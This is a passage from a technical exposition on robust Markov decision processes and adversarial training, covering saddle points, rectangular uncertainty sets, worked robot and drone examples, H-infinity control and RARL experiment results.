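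The maximin value is therefore 4.29 and the minimax value 4.74, so there is no saddle point. Knowing p at the first visit is worth the difference, 0.45. None of the agent's best responses to p = 1 is robust, because they all take action 1 first, so under p = 0 they miss the first reward and earn at most 3.84. In this example, the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the configurator leads contains no robust policy, even though the rewards are fully opposed.

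If the agent is the leader, no saddle point is needed. The agent commits to a policy, the configurator responds with the worst configuration for it, and the agent's best commitment is by definition the robust policy. Grand-Clément sets up the robust decision process in this order and proves that, with finitely many states and actions, a best policy always exists, though it may need memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives a step-by-step version in which the adversary sees each action before choosing the transition probabilities. Under suitable conditions on the uncertainty set, the agent's equilibrium policy in that game is the optimal robust policy.

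The order of moves matters less when the agent can recover from its mistakes. In this example the agent returns to the start each time, so it loses only half of the first reward by not knowing p, however long the run. With γ = 0.99, the minimax value is 49.75 and the learning agent guarantees 49.25, while the best agent without memory guarantees only 24.87. If the agent visited the start only once, it could guarantee just half of what it would earn if it knew p.

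Grand-Clément adapted the example from *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* by Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), who study this advantage of memory more generally. They also construct a policy that learns about a fixed adversary from experience, and show that it becomes optimal in the limit as γ approaches 1.

### Restoring the saddle point

In some games, it is enough to let the agent randomise. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) has an example with a single state, in which the agent picks a number a between −1 and 1 and the adversary picks a number b from the same range. The agent's reward is the square of a weighted average of the two. Suppose the agent's number has a weight of 0.75 and the adversary's a weight of 0.25:

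reward = (0.75a + 0.25b)²

If the agent must commit to a single number, its best choice is 1 or −1. The adversary responds with the opposite extreme, and the reward is 0.5² = 0.25. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is 0, and the agent gets 0.75² ≈ 0.56. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1, its average reward is 0.5625 + 0.0625b². The adversary minimizes this by choosing b = 0, so the agent's guaranteed average reward rises to about 0.56. The coin toss and b = 0 form a saddle point.

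In the example with an unknown p, the agent can already randomise, but the configurator needs more options. One fix is to let the configurator choose p at random once per run, without showing the agent the result. If it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, no policy earns more than 4.29 on average, by the averaging argument above. The agent that tosses a coin first and then learns earns 4.29 under both values of p, so the configurator can't gain by changing the odds. The two strategies are therefore best responses to each other, and the value of the game is 4.29.

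The agent must not see the result of the configurator's coin toss. An agent that knew p from the start would earn 4.74 every time, as before.

The other repair is to let the configurator choose any p between 0 and 1 and keep it for the whole run. If it chooses p = 1/2, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so every policy earns 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin at every visit also reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is, so it is guaranteed 2.37. These two strategies again form a saddle point, but the value of the game is 2.37 instead of 4.29.

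At the first visit, a fair coin toss between p = 0 and p = 1 is equivalent to p = 1/2, because both give the agent an even chance of reaching the good state. They differ from the second visit on. If the configurator has drawn p once for the whole run, the agent learns p from the first transition and collects every later reward. If p is 1/2, the first transition doesn't help the agent predict the next one, so it collects only half of the later rewards on average. The later rewards total 3.84, and half of that is 1.92, which is the difference between the expected returns of 4.29 with the coin toss and 2.37 with p = 1/2.

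Grand-Clément proves a general result that explains this. If the configurator draws new transition probabilities independently at every step, and the agent doesn't see them, the agent's expected return depends only on their average. A configurator that set p to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss at every visit would therefore have the same effect as one that fixed p at 1/2. If the configurator draws the probabilities once and keeps them, the return can depend on more than their average, because the agent can use early transitions to predict later ones.

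If a saddle point exists among policies without memory, memory can't improve the guarantee. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this as a lemma for compact uncertainty sets (closed and bounded ones, in this setting). An agent with memory can guarantee at most the minimax value, which is the same for agents with and without memory because memory doesn't help when the configuration is known. At a saddle point, an agent without memory already guarantees that value, so memory can't raise it. When p had to be 0 or 1, memory raised the guarantee from 2.37 to 4.29, so no saddle point among policies without memory existed in that case.

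Memory can still be useful when it doesn't improve the guarantee. For a fixed p anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent that tosses a coin first and then learns has an expected return of

0.45 + 3.84 × (p² + (1 − p)²)

This is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2.37, so both this agent and the one that tosses a coin at every visit are robust. But at p = 0.9, the learning agent earns about 3.60 and the coin-tossing agent still earns 2.37. The worst-case criterion doesn't distinguish between them, although the learning agent earns more for every fixed p except 1/2, where they earn the same. Grand-Clément shows that this can happen more generally. When there are finitely many possible environments and a mild technical condition holds, some policy with the best guarantee can't be improved in one environment without doing worse in another, but other policies with the same guarantee may not have this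 property.

The comparison changes if p can vary during the run. Suppose p is 1 at the first visit and 0 from then on. The learning agent correctly infers p from its first transition but then takes the wrong action at every later visit, so it earns 0.45. The agent that tosses a coin at every visit still earns 2.37. This simple policy is optimal in Grand-Clément's analysis of a configurator that can choose p afresh at each visit.

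Even with the saddle point restored, a configurator that commits first may not lead the agent to a robust policy. If it commits to p = 1/2, the agent is indifferent between all its policies. Its best responses include the robust policies, but also always taking action 1, which earns nothing if p is 0. When the rewards are opposed, the rule for breaking ties doesn't affect either party's equilibrium return, but it can determine whether the agent's policy is robust. Without a saddle point, as when p can only be 0 or 1, the best responses may include no robust policy.

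Which of the two repairs to choose depends on the environment. Wang and colleagues recommend a configurator that keeps its choice fixed when the real environment is a Markov decision process with unknown transition probabilities. If the real environment contains hidden variables that the simulator leaves out, they suggest a configurator whose choices can depend on the history, because the environment will appear to depend on the history to an agent that can't observe those variables. They warn that a configurator with too much freedom makes the agent prepare for unrealistic conditions, while one with too little leaves out variations that the agent may meet.

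## What the configurator may change: uncertainty sets

The configurator's freedom depends on the uncertainty set. A robust Markov decision process has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary one, but its transition probabilities P can be any member of a set 𝒫. The agent looks for a robust policy, which maximizes its worst-case return over 𝒫. In the basic model that Grand-Clément describes, the configurator picks one P before the run starts and keeps it. The shape of 𝒫 largely determines whether a computer can solve the problem in reasonable time, and its size affects how much return the agent gives up for the worst-case guarantee.

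### Rectangular sets

Suppose a robot works in a tiled kitchen and a carpeted hall. The designer knows only that its chance of slipping at each step is between 0.1 and 0.3 in the kitchen and between 0 and 0.2 in the hall. If the chance on one floor doesn't restrict the chance on the other, every combination of values in these ranges is possible. On a graph with one floor's chance on each axis, the combinations fill a rectangle.

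An uncertainty set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if the configurator can choose the transitions out of each state independently of those out of the others. 𝒫 is then the product of separate sets 𝒫ₛ, one for each state s, and each member of 𝒫ₛ gives the transition probabilities for all the actions in s. One can test for this by combining two configurations in 𝒫, copying each state's transitions from one or the other. If the result belongs to 𝒫 for every pair and every way of combining them, the set is s-rectangular.

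Now suppose both rooms have the same floor, and one unknown friction coefficient governs slipping everywhere. Lower friction raises the chance of slipping in both rooms, so the possible pairs of chances lie on a curve that crosses the rectangle. Copying the kitchen's transitions from a slippery configuration and the hall's from one with good grip gives a pair that isn't on the curve, so the set fails the test.

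A stronger condition is sa-rectangularity, which lets the configurator choose independently for each state-action pair. If the robot has two gaits, for example, the chance of slipping with one must not restrict the chance of slipping with the other. Grand-Clément's example with a start state, a good state and a bad state is s-rectangular, because only the transitions out of the start state are uncertain, but it is not sa-rectangular, because the same number p determines where both actions lead. Iyengar assumed sa-rectangular sets in his 2005 paper, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui in theirs.

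### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary decision process, the value v(s) is the best expected return from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′.

To get the robust version for an sa-rectangular set, suppose the agent takes action a in state s. The configurator picks a distribution p for the next state from the set 𝒫ₛₐ of those available for this pair. Its choice doesn't restrict what it can do anywhere else, so it can simply pick the p that gives the agent the least. The agent then chooses the action for which this minimum is highest:

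v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′) ]

If the set is only s-rectangular, the configurator chooses the transitions for all actions in s together, and the agent may do better by randomising. The maximum is then over probability distributions on the actions, the minimum is over 𝒫ₛ, and the sum also averages over the agent's actions.

The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at v differ by at most d in every state, putting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γd. Robust value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly, and it therefore converges to the solution from any starting guess.

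The same reasoning shows how to find the worst case for a given memoryless policy. With the policy fixed, the configurator faces its own decision process with the same states. Its "action" in state s is a choice from 𝒫ₛ, and its reward is minus the agent's expected reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made a similar exchange of roles when they designed mazes. The exchange works here because s-rectangularity lets the configurator choose in each state independently of the others, as an ordinary decision-maker can. Standard methods then find a configuration that is the worst for this policy from every starting state.

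### A worked example

A robot is either upright or fallen. It can run or walk when upright, but can only try to get up when fallen. The designer has a best guess and a range for the transition probability of each of these three actions. Any combination of values within the ranges is possible, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular.

| Action | Reward | Uncertain probability | Best guess | Range |
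|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 | Falling | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Walk | 1.5 | Falling | 0.05 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Get up | 0 | Succeeding | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Let γ = 0.9, and let both states start with a value of 0. The first round of value iteration therefore depends only on the immediate reward. Running gives the higher reward, so the values become 2 for upright and 0 for fallen.

In the second round it matters whether the robot falls. The configurator picks the highest chance of falling and the lowest chance of getting up:

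- run: 2 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0) = 3.08
- walk: 1.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0) = 3.12
- get up: 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.90

Walking is now slightly better, and the values become 3.12 for upright and 0.90 for fallen. The third round gives 4.01 for running, 4.11 for walking and 1.81 for getting up. Walking remains better in every later round, and the values converge to 12.89 for upright and 10.55 for fallen. Since each round multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9, 68 rounds are enough to bring both values within 0.01 of these limits.

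| Policy | Return if the best guess is right | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| Always run | 16.04 | 12.09 |
| Always walk | 14.13 | 12.89 |

A designer who trusted the best guess would make the robot run. The robust policy is to walk, which yields 1.91 less than running if the guess is right and 0.80 more in the worst case.

### When a saddle point exists

The proof of robustness showed that the agent's policy at a saddle point is robust. Whether a saddle point exists depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, and Grand-Clément gives separate conditions for the two kinds of rectangularity.

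If the set is compact and sa-rectangular, the maximin and minimax values are equal. There is also a robust policy that always takes the same action in a given state and is optimal from every starting distribution. Neither result requires the set to be convex (to contain every mixture of its members). The configurator can prepare the worst response to each action separately, so it gains nothing by finding out which action the agent will take. In the example above, it sets the chance of falling to 0.4 for running and 0.1 for walking, whichever the robot chooses.

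If the set is only s-rectangular, it must be convex as well as compact. The two values are then equal, and again some policy without memory is optimal from every starting distribution, but that policy may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and guarantees a return of 0.85. Always taking the same action guarantees nothing. If the configurator can vary n numbers independently in a state, the agent never has to mix more than n + 1 actions there, so it needs at most two when a single parameter governs the state.

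The example in which p must be 0 or 1 shows why convexity matters. Its uncertainty set is compact and s-rectangular but not convex, because it contains nothing between its two members, and the problem has no saddle point. Robust value iteration still runs on such a set, but it finds only the best memoryless policy, which here tosses a coin at every visit.

### What fails for general sets

Without rectangularity, the agent may need memory even when the set is convex, and it may also need to know how the run will begin. Suppose one number p, between 0 and 1, governs two states, and γ = 0, so only the first reward counts. In state A, the agent's best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In state B, the agent can take a bet with an expected reward of 2p − 1, or decline it and get 0.

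An agent that is sure to start in B should decline the bet, because p may be 0. An agent that is equally likely to start in A or B should take the bet half the time. The bet's expected return is highest when state A's is lowest, so the two offset each other and the agent's expected return is 0.25 whatever p is. Always declining would guarantee only 0. But if the agent were sure to start in B, taking the bet half the time could lose as much as 0.5 in expectation. No single policy is optimal for both starting distributions, even if it uses memory.

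Computing the worst-case return of a known policy can also be hard. Grand-Clément shows this by adapting an earlier proof based on the puzzle of whether a round trip along one-way roads can visit every town exactly once. The towns are the states. The agent has no decisions to make and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. The configurator chooses the probability that the agent takes each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each town must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out.

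The configurator tries to make the agent come home as rarely as possible. With n towns, the average time between visits home can't exceed n steps. The return can be as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if the agent comes home after exactly n steps every time, which requires the round trip to exist. A program that computes the worst-case return would therefore solve the puzzle. The puzzle is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none can. The set in this proof is convex, but the rule about incoming roads links the towns, so the set is not rectangular.

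Rectangularity is also close to necessary. Grand-Clément proves that if a compact, convex uncertainty set is not s-rectangular, and the process has at least two states and two actions, then for some rewards and some discount factor no policy is optimal from every starting distribution. For any such set, the robust Bellman equation also gives the wrong value for some choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. These results allow rewards to depend on the next state. Some non-rectangular sets don't have these problems when rewards depend only on the current state and action.

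### Fixed parameters and changing ones

A robot's payload may stay the same for a whole run, while a wet floor dries during the run. Grand-Clément considers three configurators that can choose again at every step but have different information when they choose.

The first configurator sees the agent's current state and action. It can choose a different member of 𝒫 for each state-action pair, so it is not restricted by constraints that link the pairs. The agent can therefore plan for the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains 𝒫. The second configurator sees the state but not the action, and the agent can plan for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒫, provided that this set is convex. Against either configurator, some memoryless policy is optimal, because what the agent learns about the current transition probabilities may not hold at the next visit.

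The third configurator knows what happened earlier but chooses before it sees the current state. The links between states still restrict it, and the best policy may have to change over time. In one example, a policy that changes its mix of actions after the first step guarantees a return of 0.3125, while the best policy with a fixed mix guarantees 0.30.

Letting the configurator change a parameter from step to step can greatly lower the agent's return, even if the configurator can't see the state. Suppose an agent in either of two rooms will be in room A at the next step with probability λ and in room B otherwise. It starts in A and earns 1 each time it stays in the same room. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. If λ has to stay fixed, the configurator can reduce the expected return to 4.99 by setting λ to about 0.47. If λ can change at every step, the configurator can alternate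 between 0 and 1, starting with 0, so that the agent changes rooms every time and earns nothing.

A rectangular model also gives a return of 0 here, even if every parameter stays fixed. The configurator can choose one λ for room A and another for room B, and so send the agent from A to B and from B to A with certainty. If the real λ is unknown but the same in both rooms, the rectangular model understates the guarantee by 4.99.

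This excess caution can lead to a worse decision. Suppose a robot must climb a ramp and then slide a crate across a floor with the same surface. It climbs the ramp with probability f, which increases with friction, and slides the crate with probability 1 − f. If f is between 0.2 and 0.8, its chance of completing both is at least 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The worst case in a rectangular model combines the slipperiest ramp with the stickiest floor, giving 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If another equally valuable job has a known success rate of 0.1, a robot that plans with the rectangular model will choose that job, although the ramp and crate job is more likely to succeed at every possible level of friction.

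The loss arises only when the worst values can't occur together. In the running and walking example, a slippery floor would plausibly make falls more likely and getting up harder. If one friction coefficient could bring all three probabilities to their worst values at once, the guarantee of 12.89 would be the same as for the rectangular set.

Treating a fixed parameter as one that can change also ignores what the agent could learn about it, which made a large difference in the example where p is 0 or 1 for the whole run.

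### Sizing a set from data

A designer often has records of which states followed when the agent took a given action in a given state. Let p̂ give the fraction of times each next state followed. According to Grand-Clément, applications typically use all the distributions within some distance of such an estimate, and the designer can shrink this distance where there are more observations.

One common measure is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Its radius can come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. For any group of next states and n independent observations, the chance that the observed frequency falls short of the true probability by at least ε/2 is at most exp(−nε²/2). The L1 distance is twice the largest such shortfall over all groups. With S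 possible next states there are 2^S − 2 groups to consider, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. Adding up their chances gives

probability that the L1 distance is at least ε ≤ (2^S − 2) × exp(−nε²/2)

To keep this below a chosen δ, the designer sets

ε = √[ (2/n) × ln((2^S − 2)/δ) ]

Suppose the robot ran for 100 steps and fell on 20 of them. For 95% confidence in all three ranges together, the designer can allow each range a third of the 5% chance of error, so δ is about 0.017 and the radius is 0.31. With only two outcomes, the L1 distance counts the same error twice, so the chance of falling is between about 0.05 and 0.35. Halving the width of this range takes four times as much data. The radius also grows with the number of possible next states, because there are more ways for the estimate to be wrong.

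Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p̂, p) = Σ p̂(s′) ln[ p̂(s′)/p(s′) ]

When n is large, 2n times this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, which determines the radius. For the same 20 falls in 100 steps, the range is 0.12 to 0.31. This is narrower than the L1 range, but the stated confidence is only approximate.

If the designer swaps p̂ and p, every distribution in the set gives probability 0 to anything that never happened in the data. If the robot never fell during the recorded steps, the designer would then compute the robust policy as if falls were impossible.

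The confidence in the set carries over to the policy. Let z be the guaranteed return that the designer computes, and P° the true transition probabilities. Whenever P° lies in 𝒫, the robust policy earns at least z on average, so

probability that R(π*, P°) ≥ z is at least the probability that P° is in 𝒫

With 95% coverage, the promise holds for at least 95% of the datasets that the designer might have collected.

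If P° lies outside the set, the guarantee may still hold. For example, if running causes a fall 90% of the time instead of at most 40%, the robot that always walks still gets at least 12.89 on average, because it never runs. But if walking causes a fall 30% of the time instead of at most 10%, and getting up succeeds half the time, its average return drops to 10.06. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the set to cover every true transition probability, but the designer can't know in advance which ones will matter.

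The calculation also assumes that the data come from the environment where the agent will work. If the robot collects data on a dry floor and then works on an oily one, more data only shrink the set around the wrong probabilities.

### Sets that link the states

Even when each range is sensible, combining them can be too cautious. Suppose a designer has independent estimates of 100 probabilities, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong by more than a certain amount in the harmful direction. The chance that all 100 are wrong by that much is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁰, but a rectangular set still includes that combination. Researchers have therefore looked for sets that exclude such combinations and keep the problem tractable.

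Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed building the transition probabilities from a small number of shared factors. Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over the next state, and each state-action pair mixes the factors with known weights:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ uₛₐ(i) wᵢ(s′)

For example, a taxi driver's state is the district they are in, and their action is the choice of a taxi rank. The driver knows the proportions of commuters and tourists at each rank, which are the weights, but is unsure where each type of passenger wants to go. The two distributions of destinations are the factors. If the configurator changes where tourists go, the change applies at every rank.

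Factors alone don't make the problem easier, because any uncertainty set, including the intractable ones, can be written this way with one factor for every state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore required that the configurator be able to choose each factor independently of the others. They called this condition r-rectangularity, after the number of factors, r. They showed that the maximin and minimax values are then equal, that some robust policy needs neither memory nor randomness, and that a form of robust value iteration finds it. Every sa-rectangular set is also r-rectangular, but some r-rectangular sets aren't s-rectangular.

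In their model, the reward depends only on the state and action, and this is essential. If the fare depends only on the rank, the worst tourists are those who leave the driver in the least valuable districts, wherever the ride began. But if the fare also depends on the destination, the most harmful destination may differ from one rank to another, so there may be no single distribution that is worst for all of them.

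Grand-Clément (2026) gives an example where the best policy then needs memory. There are two states and one factor, so the next state follows the same unknown distribution whatever the agent does. The agent in effect bets on which state comes next. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory guarantees a return of −3.33, while an agent that uses an early transition to guess which state is more likely guarantees −2.66. Computing a given policy's worst-case return is also NP-hard, even with a single factor. Grand-Clément credits ChatGPT with finding the proof.

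The same notes show that, when rewards don't depend on the next state, any policy without memory has the same worst-case return over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. Even if the configurator could choose the tourists' destinations separately at each rank, it would choose the same ones every time. Linking the states through shared factors therefore doesn't make the guarantee any less cautious. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's two numerical examples, the factor-based policy had a better worst case than a policy based on an s-rectangular set, and it also did better when the estimated probabilities were correct. This advantage must come from the narrower range of distributions that the factors allow in each state.

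Another approach limits how often the configurator can depart from the best guess, for instance to k times in a run. The number of departures so far becomes part of the state, and standard methods then apply. The resulting policy may be more careful while the configurator still has departures left. However, the agent has to know how many have happened, and it usually sees only the next state, which could have followed from either the best guess or a departure.

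Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied sets that limit the size of the error across all state-action pairs together, measured with an Lp norm. This family of norms includes the sum of absolute errors (p = 1) and straight-line distance (p = 2). Such a set is not rectangular, because a larger error at one pair reduces the error allowed at the others. It is a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the allowed error among the pairs. The configurator must then find the most harmful division.

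For the robot that always walks, for example, the best guess is a 0.05 chance of falling and a 0.7 chance of getting up. If the errors in these two probabilities can add up to at most 0.2, the configurator does the most harm by raising the chance of falling by the full 0.2, which reduces the robot's return to 11.47. With a rectangular set that allowed an error of 0.2 in each probability, the configurator could reduce the return to 10.65.

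With only two probabilities, the best division is easy to find. For larger problems, Kumar and colleagues used the structure of these sets to derive an equivalent problem and algorithms for evaluating a given policy. The algorithms clearly outperformed brute-force search in their experiments. They describe these as the first robust policy-evaluation algorithms for non-rectangular sets, although Goyal and Grand-Clement had already given one for factor-based sets. An evaluation algorithm finds the worst case for one policy, but the designer still has to search for the policy with the best worst case.

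## Disturbances as an opponent in control and reinforcement learning

Control engineers usually start from a single model rather than a set of possible transition probabilities, and add an unknown disturbance w at every step. The disturbance can represent a gust of wind or errors in the model. In H-infinity control, the designer imagines that an opponent chooses w. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its policy by trial and error, later adopted this idea and had the opponent learn too.

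### H-infinity control as a game

Suppose a drone should hover at a fixed point, and x is its position relative to that point along a line. At each step the controller moves the drone by u and the wind moves it by w:

x′ = x + u + w

Each step costs x² + u², so the controller is penalised for both error and effort. (Control engineers call a policy a controller, and they minimise costs where reinforcement learning maximises rewards.) If the pushes are random, independent and zero on average, the rule with the lowest average cost is u = −0.618x.

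The worst case needs some limit on the opponent, because an unlimited push does unlimited damage. H-infinity control compares the damage with the energy of the disturbance, which is the sum of w² over all steps. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation*, give the standard definition of the worst-case gain:

gain = the largest possible value of √[ Σ(x² + u²) / Σw² ]

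Here the drone starts at x = 0. For u = −0.618x, the most damaging disturbance is a long, steady push. If w = 1 at every step, the drone settles at x = 1.618, where the control cancels the push (u = −1). The cost per step is then 1.618² + 1² = 3.62, and the gain is the square root of this, 1.90. The rule u = −x undoes each push at the next step. A push of size w adds w² + w² = 2w² to the total cost, whatever comes before or after it, so the gain is √2, or 1.41.

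To find the controllers in between, the designer sets up a zero-sum game. The designer picks a bound g on the gain and charges the opponent g² for each unit of energy:

J = Σ(x² + u² − g²w²)

The controller minimizes J and the opponent maximizes it. If the controller can keep J at or below zero when starting from x = 0, whatever the opponent does, its gain is at most g.

The game can be solved with a Bellman equation, as in a decision process. Assume that its value from position x is px² for some number p. Then

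px² = min over u, max over w of [ x² + u² − g²w² + p(x + u + w)² ]

The terms in w² add up to (p − g²)w². If p is greater than g², a bigger push always pays, and the opponent can raise J without limit. If p is less than g², the opponent has one best push, and the order of the minimum and maximum makes no difference. The condition for a saddle point is therefore p < g². Setting the derivatives to zero gives u = −px′ and w = px′/g², and putting these back into the equation gives

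p = 1 + p / (1 + p − p/g²)

This is the Riccati equation for the problem. With g = 2 its positive solution is p = 1.758, which is below 4, so the saddle point exists. The controller plays u = −0.758x, and the opponent plays w = 0.190x, pushing the drone further away from its target. Since neither can gain by deviating, the controller's half of the saddle point gives a guarantee against any sequence of pushes from any starting position x₀:

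Σ(x² + u²) ≤ 1.758x₀² + 4Σw²

This controller's actual gain is 1.65, below the bound of 2. As g falls towards √2 (about 1.41), p rises to 2 and the controller approaches u = −x. There p equals g² and the saddle point disappears, so no controller can guarantee a gain below √2. As g grows without limit, the penalty on disturbances drives the opponent's best disturbance to zero, and the solution returns to u = −0.618x.

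The table sets the worst-case gain beside the average cost per step when the pushes are random with variance 1.

| Controller | Average cost with random pushes | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.618x | 1.62 | 1.90 |
| u = −0.758x | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| u = −x | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Moving from the first controller to the second raises the average cost by 3% and lowers the gain by 13%. Moving from the first controller to u = −x raises the average cost by 24% and lowers the gain by 26%, so the first half of the reduction in gain adds much less to the average cost than the second half. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies this tradeoff when random noise and an adversary with an energy budget both disturb the system. The problem reduces to the average-case problem without the adversary and to the H-infinity problem without the noise.

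A low gain also protects against errors in the model. Suppose the real drone's next position differs from the prediction by at most d√(x² + u²). The designer can treat this difference as the disturbance. If d times the gain is less than 1, the error can't keep growing, because each error produces a smaller one. The controller u = −0.618x therefore tolerates any error with d below 0.53, and u = −x tolerates d up to 0.71.

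With several state variables, p becomes a matrix P. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) gives the saddle-point condition as Rʷ − CᵀPC > 0, where the matrix Rʷ sets the penalty on a disturbance and C describes how the disturbance enters the system. Enlarging a disturbance in any direction must therefore increase the opponent's penalty more than its gain. Linear systems with quadratic costs can be solved this way even when they are large. For other systems, *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash* (2019) notes that designers can approximate the dynamics with a linear model around the normal operating point. Solving the nonlinear game directly is extremely difficult, which is one reason to let both players learn.

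### Learning both players

Morimoto and Doya brought the H-infinity game into reinforcement learning in 2005, with a learned "disturber" working against a learned controller. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks with a method that became known as RARL. They reasoned that a mismatch between simulator and reality acts like an extra force. For example, higher friction than expected resembles a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion.

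At every step, the agent and the adversary both see the state and act, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between improving the agent's policy for several rounds against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary for several rounds against a fixed agent. RARL limits the size of the adversary's force rather than penalizing its energy, and this limit determines how much disturbance the agent has to withstand. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task, and the agent learns nothing useful.

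Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained 50 policies per task with different random starting points, and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. These are the returns of the best policy from each group, measured with no adversary present:

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
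| Pole balanced on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah (a flat, two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best RARL policy was 7–8% better on two tasks and about 1% worse on two others. RARL's average over all 50 policies was better on each of the four harder tasks. Robustness therefore hardly reduced ordinary return here, perhaps because the adversary also gave the agent more varied experience.

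The RARL policies usually kept more of their return when the mass of the torso or the friction of the ground changed after training. They also did better against a new adversary trained to defeat them. But that adversary pushed on the same parts of the body as the one in training, so this test provides little evidence about other kinds of disturbance.

Some of the adversary's tactics were easy to understand. If the cart stood still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. If the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. A push the other way would have let the agent recover by slowing the cart down.

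### What the adversary acts on

A force is only one of the things an adversary can control. The choice determines which real problems the training prepares the agent for.

| The adversary changes | Usual limit | What this can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body | Largest force | Wind, collisions, contact errors |
| The agent's actions | Share of control the adversary gets | Weak or faulty motors |
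| The agent's observations | Largest shift in each reading | Sensor errors, deliberate deception |
| The transition probabilities | Distance from the simulator's own | Wrong mass, friction or other physics |

Force adversaries can do things the agent can't, such as pushing the pole when the agent controls only the cart. They can also change the force at every step, so they may make the agent too cautious about errors that stay fixed. Rectangular uncertainty sets have the same problem.

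An adversary that interferes with the agent's actions may replace some of them with its own, or it may blend a little of its own action into every one. The earlier example with reward (0.75a + 0.25b)² uses blending. Because the adversary works through the agent's motors, it can't put the body into any state that the motors couldn't produce. An adversary that alters observations doesn't act on the body directly, and does harm only by leading the agent to choose badly.

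Preparing for one kind of disturbance does not necessarily help with another. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, trained controllers for a pole on a cart in several ways, with 20 training runs for each. They then removed the adversaries and tested the controllers under a constant sideways force and, separately, with 15 combinations of pole and cart mass. The table gives average costs, so lower is better.

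| Trained against | No disturbance | Largest force | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| A force adversary (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| An adversary that replaces 10% of actions | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| An adversary that contributes 10% of every action | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |

Domain randomization over the masses gave the best result when the masses changed and the worst when a force was applied. RARL performed about the same as ordinary training. Both adversaries that acted through the motor made the cost under normal conditions several times higher without improving the result of either test. The task is easy, a fallen pole doesn't end the episode, and results varied considerably between runs, so the small gaps in the table mean little.

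### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Like the alternating training that produced the mazes, RARL's updates are not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium. Zhang, Hu and Başar looked for failures in the simplest continuous setting, the linear-quadratic game, where the equilibrium is known exactly. They could give both players exact gradients, so any failure had to come from the training scheme rather than from noisy data or the limits of neural networks.

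They used the system

x′ = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w, with cost x² + u² − 2.0736w² at each step

Without control or disturbance, x is multiplied by 2.7 at every step. The equilibrium controller is u = 5.50x. Suppose training starts from u = 4.6x instead. Without a disturbance, this controller keeps x stable, shrinking it to 63% of its value at each step. But its worst-case gain is 1.91, so a unit of disturbance energy can add up to 1.91² = 3.64 to the cost. The adversary's penalty for that unit is only 2.07, so it gains by continuing to increase the disturbance. In the experiment, its updates moved directly toward the region where x grows without limit, where the cost is undefined and training can't continue.

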